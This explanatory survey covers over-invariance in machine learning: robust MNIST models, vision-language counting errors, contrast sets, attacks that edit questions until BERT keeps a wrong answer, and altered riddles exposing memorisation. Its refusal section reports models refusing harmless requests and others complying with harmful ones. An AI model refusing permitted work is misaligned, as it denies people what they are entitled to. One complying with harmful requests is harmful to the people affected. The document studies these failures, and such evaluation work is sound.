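The ranking reverses, although all four models matched people's labels on 99% of unaltered digits. The undefended network isn't better at recognizing digits, since ordinary adversarial noise defeats it completely. It also missed the new digit two times out of three. The sample is small, with only 21 of the 100 edits at this limit meeting the 70% rule. The few-pixel attack changed more labels and gave firmer evidence in the same direction. The undefended network matched people's labels on 80% of those edits, while five defended models matched them on 27% to 58%.

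The problem also affected a model with a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2019 with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every perturbation up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 automated edits at that limit, including those that hadn't changed people's labels. The model returned the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels 63% of the time (the introduction to Tramèr's paper gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made edits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

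A program that returned each digit's original label would score about the same, because the edits changed people's answers in 37% and 88% of cases. The proof is valid, but it counts a prediction as correct when it matches the original label.

### Why more robustness training made it worse

If adversarial training allows perturbations larger than the smallest one that changes an image's class, some perturbed images keep a label that is now wrong, and successful training teaches the model that wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with perturbation limits from 0 to 0.4. Models trained at higher limits scored better on standard robustness tests but agreed less often with people on the altered digits.

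The unwanted invariance also extended to larger changes than the robustness did. A model trained at 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under attacks of that size, but only 7% at 0.4. Yet a model trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended one on edits of 0.3 and above. Even models trained to withstand changes smaller than 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended ones. Wrong labels can't fully explain that last result, because such small changes should rarely alter a digit. The result fits better with the idea that robustness training favours features that survive noise, such as the number of bright pixels, over the ones that define the digit.

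The conflict didn't show up in the training data, because MNIST consists of centred and straightened digits whose classes lie far apart, as Yang and colleagues measured. MNIST doesn't include the altered images that people relabelled.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to fix this with data augmentation, rotating and shifting the training digits slightly before adding the noise. Their attack had used similar movements to find nearby digits of another class, so the augmented images covered more of the space between classes. Augmentation made robustness at large limits harder to achieve, which is appropriate when such robustness requires giving images the wrong label. Models trained with augmentation also agreed with people more often on edits of up to 0.4. This only partly fixed the problem, since models trained at large limits still did worse than the undefended network.

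The team chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand sizeable perturbations, and because their attack needs pixel-by-pixel comparison between images to be meaningful. The percentages are therefore limited evidence about photographs, where the available defences were much weaker and two images of the same thing may share few pixel values.

### Photographs, and training that lets the label change

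For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues rely mainly on other researchers' findings. In CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues found that shifting pixels by up to 25 of the 255 brightness levels could reliably fool human labellers. Tsipras and colleagues used changes of up to 32 levels to turn one class gradually into another, and at least two defences had been designed to keep a model's label constant under changes of up to that size. In ImageNet, a patterned change of 16 levels can make a cat look like a shower curtain, another of the dataset's classes, while random noise of the same size has no meaning. These findings show that the usual kind of limit can allow edits that change a photograph's correct label. Unlike the digit experiments, they don't measure how often robust models disagree with people about the edited images.

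Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, designed a training method that allows for edits that change how a person would label an image. In CIFAR-10, they judge edits of up to 8 levels to be invisible. At 16, some altered images look partly like another class, and at 32 a person would relabel many of them. Low-contrast images change class with smaller edits than high-contrast ones.

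Standard adversarial training works poorly in this setting. When the perturbation limit in training rose from 8 to 16 levels, one widely used method's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81.1% to 64.9%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting labels, such as when a frog must still be labelled a frog after an attack has made it look partly like a deer.

Their method trains normally up to 12 levels, where they consider edits imperceptible, and then alternates between two kinds of altered image. For the first kind, the attack tries to fool the model while staying close to the original on a measure of perceptual similarity. The model has to keep its original output, because a person should see no change of class. For the second kind, the attack may make the image resemble another class, and the training target becomes a mixture:

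α·f(x) + (1 − α)·f(x + δ)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the original image, and f(x + δ) is its output for a version altered at least as strongly. When α is below 1, the target can move part of the way towards the new class.

In a large network, this matched the best earlier method's accuracy of about 85% on unaltered photographs. Accuracy under strong attacks of 8 levels rose from 56.2% to 58.0%. At 16 levels, under attacks chosen because they tend to preserve an image's appearance, it rose from 30.9% to 35.3%.

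The gains are modest, and no people relabelled the altered photographs. Training used the model's own predictions instead, so a model that is already too invariant could supply targets that keep it that way. Scoring is also a problem at 16 levels, because a strong attack can produce images that look like another class, and the test still scores them against the original label. A higher score may therefore partly reflect more over-invariance. In a smaller network, removing both the perceptual measure and the mixed target raised accuracy under a strong attack from 22.7% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 80.2% to 77.2%.

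### Familiar objects with one feature altered

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, make a similar error for a different reason. They were not trained to keep their answers constant when an image changes within a pixel limit, and the edits in these tests are plainly visible and have no such limit. Their wrong answers tend to match what they have learned about the object.

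Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chessboards, other game boards and optical illusions, and placed odd cells in patterned grids. They reviewed the generated images by hand and rejected any that were debatable. Five leading models of the time answered every question about a set of unmodified images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% for animal legs. About 76% of their answers to the altered images matched the expected wrong answer, which was usually the familiar fact. The three reasoning models did little better than the other two. Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

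The optical illusions show why original and altered images need separate scores. The models were right on 78% of the classic illusions and 24% of the versions with the opposite answer, which is consistent with often giving the textbook answer without comparing the lines. Their average across both was 50.87%, which on its own looks like guessing.

Vo and colleagues found evidence that the models' failure to count does not come from an inability to perceive the details of the image. A simple classifier trained on the output of the models' image-processing stage could determine the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Removing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. The information seems to be available, but recognition of the subject appears to override it.

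*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and added a proper human comparison. Its 554 pairs of images each differ in one count, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six. Twenty-five people saw each image for a few seconds and chose among four numbers, and the majority choice was used as the human answer.

| | Usual count | Altered count |
|---|---|---|
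| People, by majority vote | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best open model | not given here | 64.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, also among the 16, scored below the best open models on altered images too. When the models made errors on these images, they gave the usual count about 77% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given it only a third of the time. The models gave the usual count for about two thirds of images with a part removed, but for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Counting ability still matters, since accuracy also fell as the correct number grew.

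Telling the models that some images had been altered, and that they should count only what they saw, raised their average on altered images to just 53.8%. The main test ran with reasoning off, so the scores may understate what the models can do with it on. Turning reasoning on raised the average of four open models by 3.8 points, but Alzahrani and colleagues didn't try it with Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

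### When people's answers settle the matter

Once the writer's intention no longer applies, the correct reading of a handwritten digit is whatever its readers take it to be. If most people see a 3 where they used to see an 8, the label has changed. If they can't agree, the image has no clear label, and a tester should not score a model on it. The 70% threshold is a choice, and with a stricter one, fewer edits would succeed and more would be unresolved.

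The number of legs in a picture doesn't depend on a vote in this way. People usually count correctly, but they can be hurried or careless. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, people working under time limits scored from about 45% to 96%. In *CounterCount*, the majority disagreed with the annotated count on 2.5% of altered images, or about 14 of the 554. For a game board drawn by a program, the program's own count of rows is better evidence than a person's quick look. The panel is still useful because it shows whether the change is easy to see, and so whether an unclear picture could explain a model's failure.

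Human relabelling is even weaker when the answer depends on something outside the image. If radiologists agree that an altered X-ray now looks like pneumonia, their agreement establishes how experts would read it but not that a patient has the disease, because the altered image no longer records any patient's body.

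## Sentence pairs written to have different answers

When editing text, a tester can often choose a word whose meaning determines the new correct answer. Two inputs that differ in one small respect and have different correct answers form a *minimal pair*. Linguists first used the term for pairs of words such as "bat" and "pat", which differ in one sound and have different meanings.

Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences in which a small change in wording changes what a pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned them into a test of machine understanding in 2011. In a well-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammar and nearly the same words, so a program that always picks the first noun gets exactly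 one of them right.

Other pairs depend on negation, quantifiers, word order or swapped entities:

| Edit | Original | Edited version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Members may bring a guest." Can a member bring one? | "Members may not bring a guest." | Yes becomes no |
| Quantifier | "At least one dog is asleep", about a picture of two sleeping dogs | "Exactly one dog is asleep" | True becomes false |
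| Word order | "Ana repaid Ben." Who received the money? | "Ben repaid Ana." | Ben becomes Ana |
| Swapped entity | "Two cats are on the sofa", about a picture of two cats | "Two dogs are on the sofa" | True becomes false |

Adding "not" to a rule about guests doesn't change the answer to a question about opening hours, so the writer has to check that each edit changes the answer to its question.

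### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, built groups of such edits around items from existing test sets to expose gaps left by the people who write datasets. In SNLI, a dataset for *natural language inference*, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat", for example, almost never occur in SNLI pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis. A model can use this accidental pattern to guess labels, and the ordinary test set won't show whether it does, because it has the same gap.

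Researchers who knew each dataset well, usually its creators, wrote the edits. They started from a list of skills the dataset should test. For DROP, whose questions require arithmetic and comparisons over a passage, they changed "shortest" to "longest", swapped the dates of two events, or added a step of reasoning. Most edits took one to three minutes, but edits to grammatical analyses took about fifteen.

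Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process. If writers see which edits fool a particular model, they gradually tailor their edits to that model's quirks, and the finished set becomes a poorer test of the task. The researchers also doubted that a program could write the edits, because editing an item so that its correct answer changes usually takes a system that can already do the task.

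The main measure is *contrast consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. A program that always answers "no" can score 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no pairs, but its consistency is zero.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2, statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
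| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English, which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM, whether a view supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP, arithmetic and comparison | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref, what an expression refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
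| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The largest drop is nearly 26 points, on DROP. The rows aren't comparable, because the scoring rules differ and a set with five items is harder to get entirely right than a set with two.

Extra difficulty explains little of the models' decline. For four datasets, members of the team tested themselves on edits that colleagues had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, while the models lost between 4.6 and 15.2 points. The evidence is weakest for Quoref, where people lost almost half as much as the model did. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step but 47.3 on those with reordered events, so longer reasoning wasn't its main problem.

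The grammar result is the clearest sign of over-invariance. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of originals and 46.0% of edits. If these successes were independent, it would get both sentences right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%. A parser that favours one attachment regardless of the phrase produces this pattern, because it gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong.

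The models in the table date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores don't show how current language models would do on the same pairs.

### Do the writers' habits spoil the test?

A few experts wrote all the edits, and small groups of writers leave recognisable patterns in what they write. If the DROP team often changes "shortest" to "longest", a model might learn to recognise an edited question without understanding it.

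Gardner and colleagues' design partly addresses this objection. Each edit keeps most of the original wording, so an accidental clue to the original label now points to the wrong one. They also advise against training on contrast sets, so that models can't learn the editors' habits. This protection may have weakened since 2020, because the sets are public and newer models train on large amounts of web text.

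Writers' habits also limit which faults a set can find. Gardner and colleagues accept that although a low score reveals a fault, a high score can't rule one out, because nobody can write and label every possible edit. A model may have perfect consistency only because the writers never thought of an edit it would get wrong.

### Searching for questions that a model doesn't read

A program can search far more edits than an expert can write, though some bad ones will get through. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained it on SQuAD2.0, a collection of questions about short passages in which some questions have no answer.

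An example passage from Welbl and colleagues describes how Spanish forces attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked for the new name, BERT answered correctly with 98% probability. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the passage no longer contained an answer, but BERT still returned "San Mateo", with 99% probability.

The search works as follows:

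1. Replace a name in the question with another of the same type, such as one place with another. In a second version of the attack, replace any suitable word with one of the same part of speech.
2. Keep the five new questions that most raise the probability of the old answer, and edit those again.
3. Stop when the model gives the old answer *more* probability than it did for the original question, or when the limit on edits runs out.

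The condition in the last step is strict because a model that keeps the wrong answer with slightly less confidence doesn't count as fooled. With up to six rounds and 256 candidates per step, name swaps still succeeded on 54.7% of questions. Word swaps succeeded on as many as 95%.

Those rates are accurate only if the edits changed the correct answer. Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful edits of each type by hand and judged 84% of the name swaps valid, but only 51% of the word swaps. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense or kept the same answer. Discounting the invalid edits lowers the rates to roughly 46% of questions for name swaps and 48% for word swaps, which almost eliminates the large difference between the two attacks. The true rates may be higher, because many questions had more than one successful edit.

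This search puts a model in the loop, and its results bear out Gardner and colleagues' worry. RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, and BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of those. But the edits were mostly specific to one model, since only 17.5% of those that fooled RoBERTa also fooled BERT. Because the search looked for edits that would fool the model, its success rates don't estimate how often a random change of name would go unnoticed.

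### Swapping in half of another example

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoid the search with a much cruder edit. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test applies to tasks with two-part inputs. In natural language inference, they keep the hypothesis and replace its premise with one from another example chosen at random. The new premise is almost certainly unrelated, so the correct label should become "neutral". They do this with five random premises and record how often the model changes its prediction.

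The expected answer is correct only under certain conditions. The task must have a label for unrelated parts, such as "neutral" or "no answer". The test must exclude items that the model already called neutral, since their label shouldn't change. Random pairs must also be unrelated, which Elazar and colleagues checked by hand on 50 items per dataset. The expected label change was correct for 92% to 100% of items in the ten datasets they kept. SNLI failed this check because the neutral label was correct for only 70% of items. Its sentences come from image captions, and readers tend to assume that "a man" in one caption is "the person" in another, which can turn an unrelated pair into a contradiction.

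How much models relied on the premise varied greatly with the dataset. Models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their predictions at least 97% of the time. On MNLI, a larger one, the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8%. MNLI's hypotheses contain strong accidental clues to the label, and a model that never saw the premises reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

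The presence of such clues doesn't prove that a model uses them. SQuAD2.0 had strong one-sided clues too, but models trained on it dropped their answer about 98% of the time when the passage changed. BERT was among them, although Welbl and colleagues' attack had succeeded on more than half of the questions they tried. Part of the gap between these results comes from their searching for the worst edit instead of picking one at random. The size of the edit matters too, since a model can drop its answer when the new passage is about an entirely different subject but keep it when only a name changes.

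GPT-3's results on MNLI show that accuracy isn't enough. When its prompt went from no worked examples to nine, its accuracy rose, but the rate at which it changed its prediction on the new combinations fell from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised benchmark items, which would help on the original pairs but not on the new combinations.

A high score is also weaker evidence than a low one here. A model that only counts shared words would pass easily, because random sentences have few words in common.

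### Training on edited pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) used the same kind of pair to train models. They had people revise film reviews and SNLI sentences so that a different label applied, then added the revised texts to the training data and called the result *counterfactually augmented data*. When two texts differ only in the words that determine the label, a model should have fewer accidental clues to learn from.

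Automatic edits can serve the same purpose. When Welbl and colleagues added questions with randomly swapped names to BERT's training data, labelled "no answer", the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54.7% to 18.9%. The rate was 20.7% with names BERT had never seen in training, so it hadn't just memorised the swapped names. Its overall score didn't change, because it got better on questions without an answer (from 76.0 to 80.7) but worse on answerable ones (from 77.1 to 72.2).

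Results were more encouraging on a harder test. Welbl and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on passages that each contained only one number, so it could answer "how many" questions without reading them properly, then tested it on passages with several numbers. Adding swapped questions to the training data raised its score from 48.0 to 58.9, still far below the 80.5 of a model trained on varied passages.

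Elazar and colleagues found that examples with mismatched premises had different effects in training data than in a prompt. Adding them to the training data raised the rate at which one model changed its predictions on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without affecting its accuracy. Putting similar examples in GPT-3's prompt raised its rate by about 10 points and lowered its accuracy by 11 points.

### Generating the edits automatically

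*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) uses language models to write edits that people would otherwise write by hand. In its method, iFlip, a language model rewrites a text to fit a new label, and a separate classifier labels the result. If the classifier gives the new label, the process stops. Otherwise, the language model tries again with feedback, such as a written critique or a list of the words that influenced the classifier most.

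When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the edits, iFlip changed the classifier's label for over 99% of film reviews, but for only 52% to 59% of SNLI items when it edited the premise. Wang and colleagues call an edit "valid" based only on whether the classifier changed its label. An over-sensitive classifier may change its label after a meaningless edit, and iFlip would count that as a success. Repeated attempts give iFlip more chances to find such an edit.

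Feedback quality also mattered less than one might expect. With a smaller writer, the success rate on SNLI premises was 50.8% without feedback, at most 66.0% with a single kind of genuine feedback, and 67.2% with feedback that named randomly chosen words as important.

Wang and colleagues had three people rate edits to ten news articles. The raters judged how well the edits explained the classifier's decision and how practical they were, but not whether the new labels were correct. Training results can be used to check the labels indirectly, because training on wrong labels should lower accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on different data, with a range for iFlip's six kinds of feedback.

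| Training data | Film reviews | Reviews edited by people | SNLI | SNLI with premises edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.4% |
| Originals and human edits | 92.7% | 91.3% | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| Originals and iFlip edits | 87.9–93.1% | 71.1–90.9% | 37.4–40.4% | 27.0–33.0% |

Human and generated edits both helped a lot for film reviews. For SNLI premises, human edits helped, but generated ones made the classifier worse than it was with no edits. Wrong labels would explain this, although the evidence is weak because the SNLI classifier was so poor to begin with.

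The writers' habits matter more here than in contrast sets because people's edits appear in both training and testing, so a classifier could score well by learning how those people revise reviews. But the best iFlip version reached 90.9% on the human-edited reviews after training on a machine's edits, so human habits can't account for most of the gain. The amount of data might account for some of it, since adding one edit per original doubles the training set. A fairer comparison would add the same number of new, unedited examples instead.

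### Harmless and harmful requests

Safety training needs such pairs. A chatbot should explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) but refuse to explain how to kill a person, although the two requests share nearly all their words.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 clearly harmful counterparts made with minimal edits. The expected responses reflect the researchers' view of what a model should refuse in most applications, so they are partly a policy decision. A children's tutor and a tool for police investigators might reasonably refuse different questions.

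Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), wholly or partly refused 59.6% of the harmless questions. For example, it wouldn't explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. An early Mistral model refused only 1.6%, but it also complied with even the most harmful requests. People often call a model like Llama 2 over-sensitive because it reacts to alarming words. However, refusing both requests in a pair is over-invariance, and so is answering both.

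Later papers report the same two rates. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest into XSB, a benchmark of 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used the original XSTest to check a version of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned to refuse in a psychologically informed way. The refusal rates below count partial refusals of harmless prompts as refusals.

| Model | Test | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |
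|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSTest, 2023 | 8.4% | All but one of 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | XSB, 2025 | 3.9% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | XSB, 2025 | 5.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | XSB, 2025 | About 27% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | XSTest, 2026 | 3.6% | 17.0% |

Yuan and colleagues also give 57.2% for Qwen2-VL's refusals of harmless prompts, but their breakdown by type of prompt supports the lower figure.

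The fine-tuned Qwen model scores best on harmless prompts and by far the worst on harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, it refused 59.0% of the 200 harmful prompts. Afterwards, it complied with 166 of them and refused only 9 of the 250 harmless prompts, so for at least 157 harmful prompts it answered both prompts in the pair. If the test had measured only wrongful refusals, the fine-tuning would have looked like an improvement.

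In tests of only four models, Yuan and colleagues noticed that those that rarely refused harmless prompts also tended to refuse fewer harmful ones, which suggests a trade-off. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones.

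On OR-Bench, a larger collection of prompts that isn't built from minimal pairs, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek-R1 model refused 0.3% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, 0.8% and 0.2%, so a model can avoid one without making the other more often. The compliance figures are less certain than the refusal figures because the two models that judged the responses often disagreed about what counted as harmful compliance.

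Most of these models were already old by 2026, and none of the results from 2025 and 2026 covers the leading proprietary systems.

A pair also can't show whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or to its exact wording. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) therefore uses control edits, which reword a prompt without changing its intent, and checks whether the model switches from answering to refusing. For example, a model that explains how to kill a Python process but refuses to explain how to terminate one passes the safe half of the XSTest pair, even though it is too sensitive to wording.

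## Familiar problems altered so that the remembered answer is wrong

Testers can also take a problem that a model has probably seen many times, such as a popular riddle or a textbook exercise, and change one condition so that the well-known solution fails. They then check whether the model gives that solution anyway. This differs from tests that only renamed the characters in GSM8K problems, where the old answer was still correct.

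In one popular riddle, a trapped person must choose the safest of three doors. The first leads to a fire, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The third door is safest because the lion must have starved. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes two details: the first door leads to "a room of nothing", and the lion hasn't eaten in three days. The first door is now the safest, since the lion behind the third is alive and hungry.

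A model that still picks the lion probably did not find the new riddle too hard. It may have recalled the old answer, or it may have suspected that the person asking misquoted the riddle and answered the version they seemed to mean. Most altered problems may well be harder for the model than the originals, so a lower score on them could have any of these three causes.

People also stick with familiar solutions. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) cites the water-jug experiments of Luchins and Luchins, in which people kept using a complicated method although a simpler one was available. The complicated method still worked and only took more effort, whereas the old solution to an altered riddle is wrong.

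### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini and colleagues wrote 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave each riddle ten times to each of nine models. They also tested 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles. The table shows the share of correct answers for people and some of the models, and the share of original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word.

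| | Completed from memory | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 25% | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' drop in performance. Comparing people with models on the originals is less fair, because the researchers discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept answers from models that could recite it.

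Memory was measured by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue the text exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. With each standard-deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered riddle. For a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, that corresponds to a rise to about 59% on the original or a fall to about 43% on the altered version.

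Recall would produce these opposite effects, though they are modest and only correlational. Memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead to a wrong answer on the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited the same number of riddles, but Gemini scored 51 points higher on the altered ones.

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. They didn't necessarily give the old answer, as some may have recognised the genre rather than the particular riddle, especially since many of the questions end by asking how something is possible. But people given the same wording looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles.

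Some of the edits don't rule out the old answer. In one original riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, but he could still be riding a horse called Sunday. That answer counts as correct under the main scoring. The researchers had also planned in advance a stricter scoring that allows only one answer per riddle, and the models' performance drops by a large amount under that scoring too.

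### When the new problem is also harder

Mathematics problems are easier to mark, but their difficulty is harder to keep constant. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two slightly edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of US competition problems. Both versions have a different final answer from the original. The original method still works after a *simple* edit, usually a new number, but fails after a *hard* edit.

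In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible trios do. The hard edit puts the speakers in order and changes the question to the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must now sit between the other two, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the chance is 1/36.

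Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new question to the old one and answered 1/12. But in 20 repeated runs it was right half the time, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. A single failure like this is therefore weak evidence about how often a model relies on recall.

Size doesn't distinguish the two kinds of edit. When Huang and colleagues used the edited problems as queries in a text-similarity search, the matching original nearly always ranked first for both kinds.

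| Model | Originals | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Simple edits can expose a model that has memorized final answers. MetaMath-13B, one of the weaker of the 18 models tested, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple edits. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the edit and 7.8% after. Memorized answers would explain this pattern well. The two strongest models in the table lost almost no accuracy on simple edits, so their scores can't depend much on memorized answers.

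The annotators deliberately made the hard edits more difficult to solve, for example by raising the degree of polynomials or choosing numbers too large for brute force, so some of o1-mini's 16-point drop on them must come from the added difficulty. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as using a familiar method without checking that it still applied.

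For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard edits matched the original answer. Applying a remembered method to new numbers usually gives a new wrong answer, so counting how often the original answer returns would miss most of these errors.

In another test, models saw the original problem and its solution before the hard-edited version. This taught them some useful mathematics but also encouraged them to copy a method that no longer worked. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and most models gained less than five points.

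### Puzzles with a solver for an oracle

Logic puzzles make it easier to hold difficulty steady. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "Exactly one of us is a knight." Ann must be a knave and Ben a knight. If Ann instead says, "Ben is a knight," both must be knaves.

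A program generates each puzzle, replaces all or part of one statement, and solves the edited version. It keeps only edits that change the solution. The edited puzzle has the same number of people and needs the same kind of reasoning, so it should be about as difficult as the original.

Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score for a set of puzzles:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

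Accuracy is the share of original puzzles that the model solves. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still gets right after the edit. If a model solves 90 of 100 original puzzles and gets 40 of those 90 right after the edit, its score is (90 − 40)/100, or 0.5. A low score is a good result only if accuracy is high, since a model that solves none of the original puzzles scores zero.

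An unreliable model could also get a high memorisation score without having memorised anything. Xie and colleagues therefore trained models on one set of puzzles and compared their scores on that set and on unseen puzzles. After training, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini generally had higher scores on the training puzzles, reaching about 0.5 on those with eight people. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because the same program generated both sets.

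Edits to the logic exposed more memorisation than most changes of wording did. The exception was a change of wording that swapped the two roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The trained models solved almost none of these puzzles. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful.

Memorisation didn't prevent the models from learning to reason. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. Llama's consistency on its training puzzles improved during training, even as its memorisation score rose. Both can rise together because the memorisation score grows with accuracy. For example, a model might at first solve 20 of 100 puzzles and still solve 5 of those after they are edited. If it later solves 90 and still solves 40 of those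 after the edit, its consistency rises from 25% to 44% and its memorisation score from 0.15 to 0.5.

### When the edit looks like a mistake

Some altered problems look like misprints. In a standard exercise, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the cars drive away from each other, which means they never meet. The question still asks how long they will take to meet, so a helpful reader might well suspect a misprint.

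This pair comes from RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, most of them at elementary-school level. The annotators had to make each edit as small as possible while ensuring that the edited problem required a completely different solution. Models scored 52 points lower on average on the edited text problems than on the originals.

To find out whether the models were silently correcting a supposed mistake, Yan and colleagues assured them that the problem was correct and instructed them to answer it literally. In a further test, they also showed the models the original problem with its solution.

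| Model | Original | Original, with instruction | Altered | Altered, with instruction | Altered, with instruction and original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% | 34.9% |

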